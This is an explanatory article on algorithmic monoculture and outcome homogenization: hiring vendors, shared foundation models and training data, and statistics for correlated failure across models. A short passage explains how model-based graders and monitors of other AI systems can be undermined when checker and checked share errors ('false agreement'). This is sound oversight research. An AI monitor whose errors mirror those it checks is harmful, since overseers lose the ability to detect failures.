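# Algorithmic monoculture and outcome homogenization across foundation models

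## What are algorithmic monoculture and outcome homogenization?

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, or on algorithms built from the same parts. The term comes from farming, where it means planting a single crop. The main fear is that it will lead to outcome homogenization, in which the same individuals or groups get the negative outcome from every system they encounter, more often than would happen by chance. Early research studied software that screens job and loan applicants. Later research also covers language models, partly because so many products are now built on a few of them and partly because developers use one model to check another's work.

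Suppose someone applies to ten employers that all buy their screening software from one vendor, and all ten reject them. If the vendor runs one model for all its clients, the applicant has received the same judgment ten times, though the rejections look separate. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) retells a real case of this kind from a 2016 book by Cathy O'Neil. One firm after another turned down a job applicant named Kyle Behm, who eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently picked up on a mental health condition. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found that 4 percent of the people who applied to ten positions screened by the vendor pymetrics got a negative recommendation for all ten, more than chance would produce.

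In the second case, a person wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini, which come from three different companies, all recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. In early 2026, the AI company Opper tested a 50-meter version and published the results in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Forty-two of the models recommended walking, for the same reasons: the distance is short and walking saves fuel. The other eleven, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5, answered correctly. But a cautious user who consulted three of the 42 would have received the same wrong answer and the same explanation from each.

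Both people were relying on independent judgments. The applicant tries a second employer because it might see what the first missed, and the user asks a second model for much the same reason. If ten employers each reject half of their applicants and judge independently, about one applicant in a thousand will be rejected by all ten. If the ten share one model that gives an applicant the same verdict everywhere, half of all applicants will be rejected by all ten. Each employer's rejection rate is 50 percent in both cases, so inspecting the employers one at a time won't reveal the difference.

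### A narrow definition and a wider one

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses "algorithmic monoculture" narrowly, to mean that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In its mathematical model, a single vendor gives every firm that buys from it the same ranking of candidates. A firm that does not buy uses its own evaluator, which is less accurate but independent of every other firm's.

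That setting is convenient for proving theorems, but in real markets a vendor may customize its product for each client, and a client may combine the vendor's score with other information. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, therefore widened the definition to include systems that are similar because they were built from shared parts. One of their examples is the software that colleges use to manage enrollment. An earlier study had found five to ten prominent vendors in that market with markedly similar methods, so two colleges could buy from different vendors and still treat the same students badly.

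The wider sense has caught on. Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Pluralism*, count reliance on the same or similar datasets as monoculture, along with reliance on the same or similar models. It is also the only sense in which language models from rival developers could form a monoculture at all, because the rivals are not running each other's finished systems. (A neighboring term, "generative monoculture", is about something else. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) uses it for the loss of variety in what a model writes, compared with the variety in its training data.)

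The opposite of monoculture is polyculture, which for Hedden and Raghavan means that different decisions use different algorithms. To reduce shared failure, the algorithms' errors must also be at least partly independent. Two programs can have no code in common and still fail on the same people, and applicants gain nothing from this kind of variety.

The literature on algorithmic monoculture relies heavily on an analogy to farming. A single pathogen can destroy a whole harvest if every field has the same crop, while a farmer who grows several crops will probably lose only one. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that computer security researchers adopted the comparison long ago, and that two legal scholars applied it to credit scoring, where lenders' methods had converged and then failed together when the economy declined. The analogy doesn't show by itself that algorithmic monoculture is harmful,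 because a blight destroys food, whereas a shared hiring algorithm changes who is employed but not how many people are, if the number of jobs is fixed.

### Homogeneous outcomes

Monoculture describes how decision-makers choose their tools, while outcome homogenization describes what happens to the people they make decisions about. One can occur without the other.

The basic event is a systemic failure, in which every system that a person encounters fails that person. If the failure is a rejection, it is called a systemic rejection. A single systemic failure is weak evidence of homogenization, because inaccurate systems will sometimes all fail the same person by chance, and the less accurate they are, the more often this happens. *Picking on the Same Person* therefore compares the observed rate of systemic failure with an independence baseline, the rate expected if each system kept its own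 failure rate but failed people independently of the others. The further the observed rate is above this baseline, the more homogeneous the outcomes are. Other names for the harm include "algorithmic blackballing" and "systemic exclusion".

This definition does not require an algorithm. Human hiring managers can also reject the same applicants, either because their companies need the same skills or because the managers hold the same prejudices. But differences between managers have tended to protect applicants. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study of interview decisions in which 21 percent of the firms accounted for 46 percent of the racial bias, so an applicant who faced prejudice at one company had some chance of being treated better at another. The worry is that monoculture removes this variation.

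Systemic rejection is not always unjust. Someone who has not passed the bar exam should expect every law firm to reject them, and when applicants outnumber jobs, some applicants will not get one. A high rate of shared rejection is a reason to examine who is being rejected and why, which cannot be determined from the rate alone.

Kleinberg and Raghavan mainly studied how monoculture affects decision-makers, asking whether firms that share an algorithm end up with worse hires overall. They mention applicants being "locked out of the market" as a separate concern, and Bommasani, Creel and their co-authors focus on that concern. An argument that monoculture is harmless to firms does not show that it is harmless to applicants, or vice versa.

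The component-sharing hypothesis, which links algorithmic monoculture to outcome homogenization, is that deployed systems will produce more homogeneous outcomes if they share components, such as training data or models. This could fail, for instance, if the shared component is so much better than what each builder would have made alone that it removes errors the separate systems would all have made on the same people. The first experiments, in *Picking on the Same Person*, supported the hypothesis fairly well for shared training data but only inconsistently for shared models.

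### What systems can share

The most direct kind of sharing is when several users rely on the same deployed model. In the pymetrics data, 42 models screened applicants at more than one company. If such a model rejects an applicant for one company, it will reject the same applicant for the next because it is the same model. Only this kind of sharing falls under the narrow definition.

Clients may also have different models from the same vendor. Pymetrics scores applicants on how they play a set of online games, and it trains a separate model for each client. It uses the game records of at least 50 of the client's current employees as examples of whom to recommend, and random profiles from its own database as examples of whom not to. The employees differ from client to client, but the database is the same, as are 12 of the games for every position. The vendor also stores an applicant's game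 results and reuses them for any further application within 330 days, so one poor performance can affect a person's applications to several employers. The market for such tools is also concentrated. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* records that HireVue, another vendor, had over 30 percent of the Fortune 100 as clients according to a 2021 figure, and over 60 percent by May 2023.

The layer below the vendor is the base model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for a model that learns from broad data and that others can adapt to many tasks. The first stage of building one is pretraining. A developer takes a very large body of text, called the pretraining corpus, and trains the model on a task that needs no human labeling, typically predicting a missing word or the next one. Each wrong prediction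 leads to a small adjustment of the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the result is a base model that has learned a good deal about language and the world.

A base model is designed to be adapted to specific tasks, such as screening résumés, answering customers or flagging hate speech. Developers may fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of examples from the task so that its parameters change. They may instead leave the parameters unchanged and fit a small classifier on top, which researchers call probing. For some uses, a written instruction is enough. How much two systems built on the same base model share therefore depends on how they were adapted. They have the whole base model in common if both are probed, but less if both are fine-tuned, because fine-tuning changes each copy differently.

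Pretraining is so expensive that it is worth the money only if many people reuse the resulting model, and many do. Users downloaded BERT, an early foundation model for text, 24 million times in one month of 2022. But a flaw in the base model can pass to everything built on it, according to the 2021 report. An employer who switches vendors to get a second opinion may not know that both vendors adapted the same base model, and may have no easy way to find out.

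The deepest level is the training data. Two lenders can each build a model from scratch using the same credit records. Two language model developers with no business relationship and no shared code, staff or models can still pretrain on much of the same text. If that text repeats a misconception often enough, both models may learn it.

### Many ways to be wrong

In the car wash question, the person harmed is someone who trusted the models' agreement. There is a decent argument for that trust. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so models that know the answer will all give it, while models that don't will make different mistakes. When several models give the same answer, it is therefore probably right. Liu (2026) makes this argument in *LLMs as a Jury*.

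Agreement between two models is much stronger evidence that an answer is correct when their errors are independent. Suppose each model is wrong 10 percent of the time, and its wrong answers are spread evenly over ten possibilities. If the errors are independent, both models are right 81 percent of the time and give the same wrong answer once in a thousand questions, so when they agree, they are wrong about one time in 800. If the second model instead makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, they always agree and are wrong one time in ten, the same error rate as a single model.

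The argument depends on two conditions that are easily confused. The models must not go wrong on the same questions, and when they do, they must not choose the same wrong answer. Liu's mathematical treatment assigns a separate quantity to each condition. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) expresses the second as a limit on the share of wrong votes that any one wrong answer attracts. If no wrong answer ever attracts more than half of the wrong votes, any answer with more than half of all the votes must be right. If the limit is a third, any answer with more than a third of all the votes must be right. But if a single misreading attracts every wrong vote, even unanimity doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. This is always the case for questions with only two possible answers, because there is only one wrong answer to choose. The car wash question was one of these, so the argument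 depended entirely on the models failing at different times.

More possible answers do not always help. Liu gave four models from four developers a physics problem about a synchrocyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, in which the task was to work out a number of revolutions. All four returned 2,500. The correct answer was 3,536. Slips in arithmetic would have scattered, as Liu points out, and these did not, because the four had set up the problem in the same way. (The two figures differ by a factor of √2, which also looks more like an assumption than a slip.)

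The broader idea is usually called the wisdom of crowds. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, stress that it has always depended on errors being at most weakly correlated. Human crowds often meet this condition because people have led different lives and draw on different sources. Language models with overlapping training text and similar training goals are much less likely to meet it. They can also agree for reasons unrelated to the question. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, lists possible reasons that include a memorized rule of thumb and a bias toward options in a certain position on a multiple-choice test.

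Shared errors matter because developers now rely on models to grade other models' answers, filter training data and monitor deployed systems. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) observe that all of these uses depend on the assumption that the checker and the checked fail differently, and that hardly anyone tests it. They call it false agreement when two models accept the same false claim. When models disagree, the person in charge can see where to look, but false agreement is indistinguishable from the outside from two models being right.

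## How is shared failure measured?

Measuring shared failure requires a record of how several systems treated the same people or answered the same questions. Suppose two screening systems each assess the same 1,000 people, and each fails 200. If 100 people fail both screenings, then 100 fail only the first, 100 fail only the second, and 700 pass both.

If the failures were independent, the second system would fail a fifth of the 200 people the first one fails. This gives an independence baseline of 40 joint failures, compared with 100 observed. Different ways of turning that gap into a score can rank the same pairs of systems in opposite orders.

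### The homogenization ratio

The simplest way is to divide, as Bommasani and colleagues do in *Picking on the Same Person*:

homogenization ratio = (share of people whom every system fails) ÷ (product of the systems' failure rates)

In the example this is 0.10 ÷ (0.20 × 0.20) = 2.5, so the two systems fail the same person two and a half times as often as they would by chance. A ratio of 1 matches chance exactly, and 0 means the systems never all fail the same person. The formula works for any number of systems.

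Dividing by the baseline only partly separates homogenization from accuracy, because the ratio's maximum depends on the failure rate. If two systems each fail people at rate *f*, their joint failure rate is at most *f*, so the ratio is at most *f* ÷ *f*² = 1/*f*. This maximum is 20 at a 5 percent failure rate and only 2 at 50 percent. Two systems that fail the same 500 people out of 1,000 therefore score 2, which is less than the 2.5 in the example, where only half of each system's failures are shared.

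The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two failure records avoids this when the failure rates are equal:

error correlation = (joint failure rate − *f*₁*f*₂) ÷ √(*f*₁(1 − *f*₁) × *f*₂(1 − *f*₂))

The correlation in the example is 0.06 ÷ 0.16 = 0.375, and it would be 1 for the two systems that fail the same 500 people. Keeping the correlation at 0.375 and changing only the failure rate shows how much the ratio depends on that rate (counts are per 1,000 people).

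| Failure rate of each system | Joint failures expected by chance | Joint failures at a correlation of 0.375 | Homogenization ratio | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5 | 20 | 8.1 | 20 |
| 20% | 40 | 100 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 50% | 250 | 344 | 1.4 | 2 |

From the top row to the bottom, the ratio falls from 8.1 to 1.4, while the number of people failing twice, beyond those expected by chance, rises from 18 to 94. If a study finds a higher ratio among more accurate systems, the difference may be due only to their accuracy.

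The ratio's ceiling also depends on the number of systems. For *k* systems with the same failure rate *f*, it is 1/*f*^(*k*−1), so ten employers who share one model that rejects half of all applicants have a ratio of 512. Bommasani and colleagues discuss an alternative that divides the joint failure rate by the failure rate of the best single system. It gives 0.5 in the example and can never exceed 1, but the value expected by chance is not fixed (here it is 0.2). They think this measure may suit consumer products such as voice assistants, where one good option is enough for most people, but otherwise prefer the ratio because it is simple to interpret.

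### Applicants who apply to different positions

The basic ratio assumes that everyone meets every system. Job applicants don't, and some positions are much more selective than others. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* handles this with the Poisson-binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of successes in a series of independent trials when every trial has its own success rate. An applicant to three positions that recommend 50, 60 and 70 percent of their applicants has a 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 6 percent chance of three rejections, a 29 percent chance of one recommendation, 44 percent of two and 21 percent of three. Bommasani and colleagues work out this distribution for each applicant from the positions that person actually applied to, then average over applicants:

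baseline rate of *t* recommendations = average over applicants of Poisson-binomial(selection rates of the applicant's own positions), evaluated at *t*

The observed rate at *t* = 0 is how often firms X, Y and Z all reject the same applicant. The baseline rate is how often three randomly chosen applicants, one at each firm, would all be rejected.

Calculating the baseline from the positions each person applied to avoids a false finding of homogenization. Suppose half of the applicants each apply to two positions that reject 80 percent of applicants, and the other half each apply to two that reject 20 percent. Even if the decisions are independent, 64 percent of the first half and 4 percent of the second will get two rejections, or 34 percent overall. An analyst who used the pooled rejection rate of 50 percent would expect 25 percent and mistake the difference for homogenization.

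The distribution also includes people who succeed everywhere, whom the ratio leaves out. In the two-system example, independence predicts that 640 people get through both systems, 320 through one and 40 through neither. The observed figures are 700, 200 and 100. More people than expected are at both extremes, and those who lose out would otherwise have had one success.

### Individuals and groups

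Sometimes nobody can link one person's outcomes across systems, because of privacy rules or because the systems serve different people, such as employers in different states. Researchers can then ask whether the same groups do badly everywhere. The group version of the ratio is:

group ratio = (weighted average over groups of the product of the systems' failure rates for that group) ÷ (product of the systems' overall failure rates)

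Suppose the 1,000 people form two groups of 500, and each system fails 30 percent of one group and 10 percent of the other. The overall failure rate is still 20 percent. The group ratio is (0.5 × 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.01) ÷ 0.04 = 1.25, half the individual ratio. If each system fails 20 percent of both groups, the group ratio is 1 and shows no shared failure, even though both systems still fail the same 100 people.

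The individual and group ratios can differ because the group ratio depends only on each group's failure rates, which are the same whichever members a system fails. Bommasani and colleagues show this with four people in two groups of two. If the first system fails one member of each group and the second fails the other member, no one is failed by both, so the individual ratio is 0. If both systems fail the same member of each group, the individual ratio is 2. The group ratio is 1 in both cases. Looking at finer groups therefore doesn't always reveal more homogenization.

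The result also depends on how the groups are weighted. The paper offers equal weights, weights by frequency, and a version that uses only the group with the highest joint failure rate (this gives 2.25 in the 30-and-10-percent case). Weighting by frequency can leave a small group with little effect on the result, because the formula multiplies a group's shares across deployments. With two systems and two groups, a group that makes up 10 percent of the people each system handles gets a weight of only about 1 percent.

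### Rejections and errors

All of these formulas need a definition of failure, and the literature uses two. The experiments in *Picking on the Same Person* count every wrong prediction as a failure, even a wrongly favorable one that would benefit the person. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* counts rejections, deserved or not. Ratios from the two studies aren't directly comparable, because they measure different harms.

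The difference can be large. Suppose that 80 of the 1,000 people lack a license that the job legally requires, and both systems correctly reject them. Each system also rejects 120 of the remaining 920, including 20 people whom both reject. Chance alone would produce an overlap of about 16. Excluding the 80 unlicensed people lowers the ratio from 2.5 to 1.3 and the correlation from 0.375 to 0.04, so nearly all of the apparent homogenization came from both systems correctly rejecting the same people.

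Excluding justified rejections from the measure requires knowing which applicants deserved to be rejected. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicant quality, so they can't tell whether the people whom every model rejected would have done the jobs well. In hiring, people may not agree on who deserved to be rejected, because merit is partly a matter of judgment. Even correct rejections can do serious harm if together they leave someone without any work.

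One workaround is to have people supply the missing answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) asked language models to rate how well résumés fit job descriptions, and labeled 450 of the pairs by hand. They subtracted the human rating from each model's rating and correlated the differences between models. This is reasonable, but an unusual human rating shifts every model's difference in the same direction, so part of the correlation may come from the human ratings.

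### Error consistency

When correct answers exist, researchers often use a score from the study of vision. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, wanted to know whether image-recognition networks and people find the same pictures difficult. Two very accurate viewers will agree on most pictures whatever their methods: at 90 percent accuracy each, chance alone makes them both right or both wrong 82 percent of the time. The score, called error consistency, applies Cohen's kappa, an older statistic for agreement between two raters, to the record of right and wrong answers:

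error consistency = (observed overlap − expected overlap) ÷ (1 − expected overlap)

The observed overlap is the share of cases in which both systems are right or both are wrong. With accuracies *a*₁ and *a*₂, the expected overlap is *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂). In the two-system example, counting each failure as an error, the observed overlap is 0.80 and the expected overlap is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Error consistency is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375.

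That matches the correlation because the two systems have equal failure rates. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, when the rates are equal, the number is also the probability that one system copies the other's result instead of producing its own independently. If the second system copies the first on 375 people, it repeats 75 failures. On the other 625, the systems fail independently and both fail on 25, for a total of 100 joint failures.

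This reading no longer holds when the systems differ in accuracy, and the highest possible score falls below 1. Suppose the second system fails 400 people, including all 200 whom the first one fails. The overlap is as large as it can be, yet error consistency is only 0.55 (and the correlation 0.61). Error consistency is 0 if only one system makes errors, however many it makes, and undefined if neither does. Klein and colleagues conclude that the score is straightforward to interpret only when the systems have similar accuracy.

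Small samples also make error consistency hard to estimate precisely. Klein and his co-authors simulated pairs of systems with a true error consistency of 0.5 and found that the 95 percent confidence interval was about 0.2 wide even with 400 trials. For the 1,000 people in the example, the interval around 0.375 runs from roughly 0.30 to 0.45. With 100 people, it would run from about 0.15 to 0.60, which is too wide to tell most pairs of systems apart.

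A high score doesn't prove that two systems work the same way, because some cases are hard enough that very different systems will get them wrong. Geirhos and colleagues treat similar errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy.

### The same wrong answer

Error consistency depends only on whether each answer was right, so it counts two different wrong answers as agreement. This loses no information when a question has only two options, because two wrong answers must then be the same, but language models often answer questions with more.

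Suppose the example now describes two language models answering 1,000 questions with four options each. Both models are wrong on 100 questions, and on 60 of those they choose the same wrong option. Kim and colleagues use the most direct measure:

agreement when both are wrong = (questions with the same wrong answer) ÷ (questions both models get wrong)

Here, when both models answer a question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The measure covers only joint errors because accurate models agree on many correct answers, which would obscure how often their mistakes match. Models that picked wrong options at random would agree a third of the time, since each question has three wrong options. For questions with varying numbers of options, the chance rate is the average of 1/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of options. On one set where most questions had ten options,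 the chance rate was 12.7 percent.

This measure leaves out how often both models get the same question wrong. If they had only ten joint errors and gave the same wrong answer on six, the figure would still be 60 percent, but each model would be right on nearly all the questions the other got wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combine both aspects in Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). It has the same form as error consistency, (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected), with different terms:

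observed agreement = average over questions of the sum, over all options, of *p*₁(option) × *p*₂(option)

expected agreement = *q*₁*q*₂ + (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂) × average of 1/(*n* − 1)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities that the two models assign to an option, and *q*₁ and *q*₂ are the average probabilities they assign to the correct option. The observed term is how often the models would agree if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. The expected term has one part for chance agreement on the correct option and one for chance agreement on a wrong option, assuming that a model is equally likely to choose any of the wrong options.

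If only the chosen answers are known, each gets a probability of 1. Observed agreement in the example is then 0.70 + 0.06 = 0.76, expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 ÷ 3 = 0.653, and CAPA is 0.31. Changing the number of identical wrong answers shows how the three measures differ.

| Same wrong answer, out of 100 joint errors | Agreement when both are wrong | Error consistency | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
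| 0 | 0% | 0.375 | 0.13 |
| 33 | 33% | 0.375 | 0.23 |
| 60 | 60% | 0.375 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 100% | 0.375 | 0.42 |

In the first row, the models never share a wrong answer, but CAPA is still above zero because both are right on 700 questions, more than the 640 expected by chance. A positive CAPA therefore doesn't prove that models share wrong answers. For open-ended answers, Goel and colleagues recommend counting exact matches and dropping the second part of the expected term, because two models are very unlikely to produce the same wrong text by chance.

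Comparing probabilities instead of top answers has advantages when models are unsure. If one model splits its probability 49 to 51 between two options and another splits it 51 to 49, their top answers differ although the models are almost identical. If one is 99 percent sure of an option and the other is 51 percent sure of it, their top answers match although the models are quite different. CAPA's observed agreement is about one half for both pairs. The drawback is that the score also depends on confidence. If a model put 70 percent on the correct option and 10 percent on each of three wrong options for every question, its CAPA with an exact copy of itself would be zero.

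The assumption that wrong options are equally tempting is often false, because test writers include some to catch common mistakes. Any two models that choose those options will look alike. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, instead estimate the chance of a match from other models' answers. They take the questions that at least one of the two models gets wrong and compute the share on which both give the same wrong answer. In the example this is 60 out of 300, or 0.20, which is the rate of joint failure (one third) times the rate of agreement when both are wrong (0.6). If other models' wrong answers match half the time, the chance value is 0.056 and the corrected score is 0.15.

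The correction suits its purpose of finding pairs of models that are more alike than most, but it's less suitable for detecting a monoculture. When all the models share a misconception, their matching answers raise the estimate of chance agreement, so no pair stands out for sharing it.

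## Do systems built from the same data or base model fail the same people?

To test the component-sharing hypothesis, researchers have to know what went into each system, and vendors rarely disclose it. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found homogeneous outcomes in several settings, but it had too little information about how the companies had built the systems to test whether shared components were the cause. Researchers who build the systems themselves can run this test by changing what the systems share and seeing which people they fail.

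### Shared training data

Bommasani and colleagues ran the first such experiments in *Picking on the Same Person*. They used three datasets: German Credit (loan applicants), US census data, and data on law students. In the "fixed" condition, every model was trained on the same sample of people. In the "disjoint" condition, each model was trained on a separate sample with no people in common, though all the samples came from the same dataset.

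Sharing a sample usually raised homogenization. Accuracy alone affects the homogenization ratio, but error rates were nearly identical with and without a shared sample, so accuracy can't explain the increase.

The comparison between conditions also answers an objection to many measurements of shared failure, that some people are harder to classify than others. Suppose two models each fail 5 percent of the easy half of a population and 35 percent of the hard half, and err independently within each half. Each fails 20 percent of people overall, so the independence baseline for joint failure is 4 percent. The difference in difficulty alone raises joint failure to 6.25 percent, about 1.6 times the baseline. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found that adding difficulty to the baseline can remove much of the correlation that simpler baselines show. In the data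 experiments, the hard cases are present in both conditions, so they can raise both ratios but don't easily explain the gap between them.

The effects of sharing were generally larger for individuals than for racial groups. This is probably because two large samples from one population contain much the same relationship between race and outcome, so models trained on either will have similar failure rates for each group. A new sample mostly changes which members of a group a model fails, which does not affect the group ratio.

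The disjoint models were not fully independent, because their training samples came from the same dataset. If the lenders behind a dataset discriminated, every sample drawn from it will contain that discrimination, even if the samples share no records. Companies with data from different sources might fail the same people less often than the disjoint models did. If so, the experiment understates the effect of sharing data.

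### Failures from the sample and failures from the seed

Whether models trained on the same sample fail the same person depends on why they fail. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) say that a model may fail a person because the sample is unrepresentative in a way that matters for that person, or because of random choices made during training, such as the parameters' starting values. Developers control these choices with a number called the seed.

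Suppose five employers each train a model, and each model has a 20 percent chance of misjudging a certain applicant. If the error depends only on the random seed, five models with independently chosen seeds will all misjudge the applicant about once in 3,000 times (0.2⁵), even if they share a dataset. If the error depends only on the training sample, five models trained on the same sample will all misjudge the applicant 20 percent of the time, even with different seeds. Training each model on an independent sample would lower that rate to about one in 3,000.

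Cohen and colleagues prove that no training method can always overcome a bad sample. In a simple interpretation of their proof, the sample is missing a small group of qualified people. If the group makes up one in 1,000 of the population and the sample has 1,000 records, the chance that the sample contains nobody from the group is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. Such a sample contains no evidence to distinguish these people from those a model should reject, so every model trained on it may reject them. Reducing the chance of missing the group to 1 percent takes about 4,600 records, and reducing it to 0.01 percent takes about 9,200. In general, the amount of data has to grow at least in proportion to log(1/γ), where γ is the highest acceptable probability that all the models fail a given person.

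Disjoint samples therefore help partly because together they contain more people than the single fixed sample. Five employers with separate samples of 1,000 will all miss the group about 0.7 percent of the time. If they pool those samples and each train on all 5,000 records, the chance of missing the group is the same, but whenever the pool includes anyone from the group, all five models can learn from them. A company deciding whether to pool its records with a competitor's faces a different choice from the one in the experiment.

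There is also a more hopeful result, for learning methods that are "replicable". With the seed held fixed, a replicable method gives nearly the same predictions on different samples. It sounds backwards that this kind of stability should produce variety. But if the sample hardly matters, the seed must account for most of the errors, and each employer can draw a new seed. For a person whom a single model misjudges with probability *q* (below one half), Cohen and colleagues show that, for most samples:

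probability that all *k* models fail the person ≤ (2*q* + √*ρ*)^*k*

*ρ* is an upper limit on how often two samples lead to different predictions for the person under the same seed. The bound holds for at least a 1 − √*ρ* share of samples. With *q* at 10 percent and *ρ* at 1 percent, five models trained on the same data all fail the person at most 0.24 percent of the time, for at least 90 percent of samples. But replicable methods need a lot of data, and the paper recommends separate samples as the more efficient choice in typical cases.

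### Shared learning methods

Systems trained on the same data can differ in how they learn from it. Jo, Garg and Raghavan trained 57 models on half of a census dataset to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then tested them on the other half. Forty were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Fifteen were neural networks, and two were logistic regressions, which add up weighted characteristics of the person.

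The researchers first tested the random forests alone, using a baseline that accounted for each model's ability and each case's difficulty. The forests showed almost no excess correlation, because a person misjudged by every forest looks like a hard case when there are no other kinds of models for comparison. The correlation among the forests emerged as the researchers added the other kinds of models, because some of the apparently hard cases were hard only for forests.

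The last step of the experiment added 25 artificial models whose chance of success was the same for every person. This step is less informative about forests, because such models make the difficulty estimates more equal regardless of what the real models have in common. The earlier steps suggest that a shared learning method makes models more likely to fail the same people. But all 57 models had the same training data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

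Jo and colleagues prove that a baseline with enough hidden traits can make any pattern of agreement look independent. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance which sources of agreement they consider unproblematic and will adjust for. Case difficulty is a reasonable choice, but if cases are hard only because every model learned from the same poor data, adjusting for difficulty will hide the effect that the component-sharing hypothesis predicts.

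### Shared base models

Bommasani and colleagues also tested whether sharing a foundation model makes outcomes more homogeneous across tasks. For images, they used CLIP, a model OpenAI trained on pictures paired with text, on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labeled with facial features. For language, they used RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on four text classification tasks.

The experiments compared ways of producing a system for a task, which differ in how much of the base model they leave alone.

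| Method | What training changes | Share of the base model left unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | Only a simple classifier on top of the base model | 100% |
| BitFit | The classifier and the bias terms, which are constants added inside the network | About 99.9% |
| Full fine-tuning | Every parameter, starting from the base model's values | About 0% |
| Training from scratch | Every parameter, starting from random values | No base model |

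The training method had a large effect on homogenization, for both images and text. The vision models trained from scratch were the most homogeneous, even though they had no base model in common. If sharing more of a model makes outcomes more homogeneous, these models should have been the least homogeneous. Systems built by linear probing should have failed together most often, followed by BitFit and then full fine-tuning.

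One plausible explanation is that these models still shared their training photographs. A model trained from scratch on CelebA learns only from CelebA, so it can pick up misleading patterns there, such as a feature that happens to appear mostly with one hairstyle. A model built on CLIP also uses what CLIP learned from a much larger and more varied collection of images, so it may depend less on those patterns. If so, the result fits with the data experiments, and a shared base model can sometimes reduce shared failure by making up for a narrow dataset. However, the experiment did not isolate this mechanism, and changing the adaptation method can also change accuracy, which makes this comparison harder to interpret than the one between fixed and disjoint samples.

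The share of unchanged parameters is also a poor measure of how much two systems have in common. Full fine-tuning can change every parameter, just as training from scratch can, but it usually changes each one only a little, so two fine-tuned copies keep most of what the base model learned. BitFit leaves almost as many parameters unchanged as linear probing does. But the few constants it changes are spread throughout the network, so it can alter how the model processes an input at every stage, while a probe can only reinterpret the final result.

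### Equally accurate models that disagree

Fairness researchers have also worried about the opposite of homogenization, called predictive multiplicity, in which several models are about equally accurate overall but give different predictions for the same person. A bank choosing among such models may reject an applicant only because it happened to pick one model rather than another.

For two models with the same error rate on a yes-or-no decision, the two worries are directly related:

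disagreement rate = 2 × (error rate − joint error rate)

Two models that each misjudge 20 percent of people never disagree if they make exactly the same errors. They disagree on 32 percent of people if their errors are independent, and on 40 percent if they never err on the same person. So when models share fewer failures, they disagree more, unless they also become more accurate.

With more than two models, both problems can be serious at once. Ten models could each reject half of all applicants, with all ten rejecting the same 10 percent, all ten accepting another 10 percent, and the other 80 percent getting mixed results. Most applicants' outcomes would then depend on which model evaluates them, which is multiplicity. Yet systemic rejection would be about 100 times as common as it would be if the models were independent.

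Systems built from the same base model can still reach different decisions about the same person. Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues studied language models fine-tuned to classify records from tables, the format of much financial and medical data (*Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, 2024). Fine-tuned versions that performed equally well could give conflicting predictions for the same input. A different random seed or a minor change to the training data was enough to cause this multiplicity.

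*Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a review of this research, concludes that some controlled multiplicity is desirable when homogenization is a bigger concern than arbitrary treatment of individuals. It also notes that the public remains skeptical of deliberate randomness in decisions.

Variety among good models won't necessarily help everyone, either. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that structural biases can lead all the equally good models to rate the same qualified people as risky, in which case choosing a different model from the set wouldn't help them.

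### Fifty language models

In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt (2025) tested both concerns on the same 50 language models, using six prediction tasks and four variations of the prompt. The set included leading commercial models and open models ranging from 1 billion to 141 billion parameters.

Their software builds on folktexts, a package that Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner introduced in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*. The package obtains risk scores from language models and checks them against US census data. In the income task, the prompt gives a person's characteristics, including age, education, occupation and weekly working hours. The prompt variations change, for example, the layout and the order of these facts.

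The main setup was zero-shot, meaning the prompt contained no solved examples. According to socialfoundations' *Monoculture and Multiplicity*, the study's public code repository, the researchers selected models whose accuracy was within 0.05 of the best. If the best model is right 80 percent of the time, any model that is right at least 75 percent of the time qualifies. The restriction matters because models with very different accuracy must disagree about some people, and that disagreement would be weak evidence about multiplicity.

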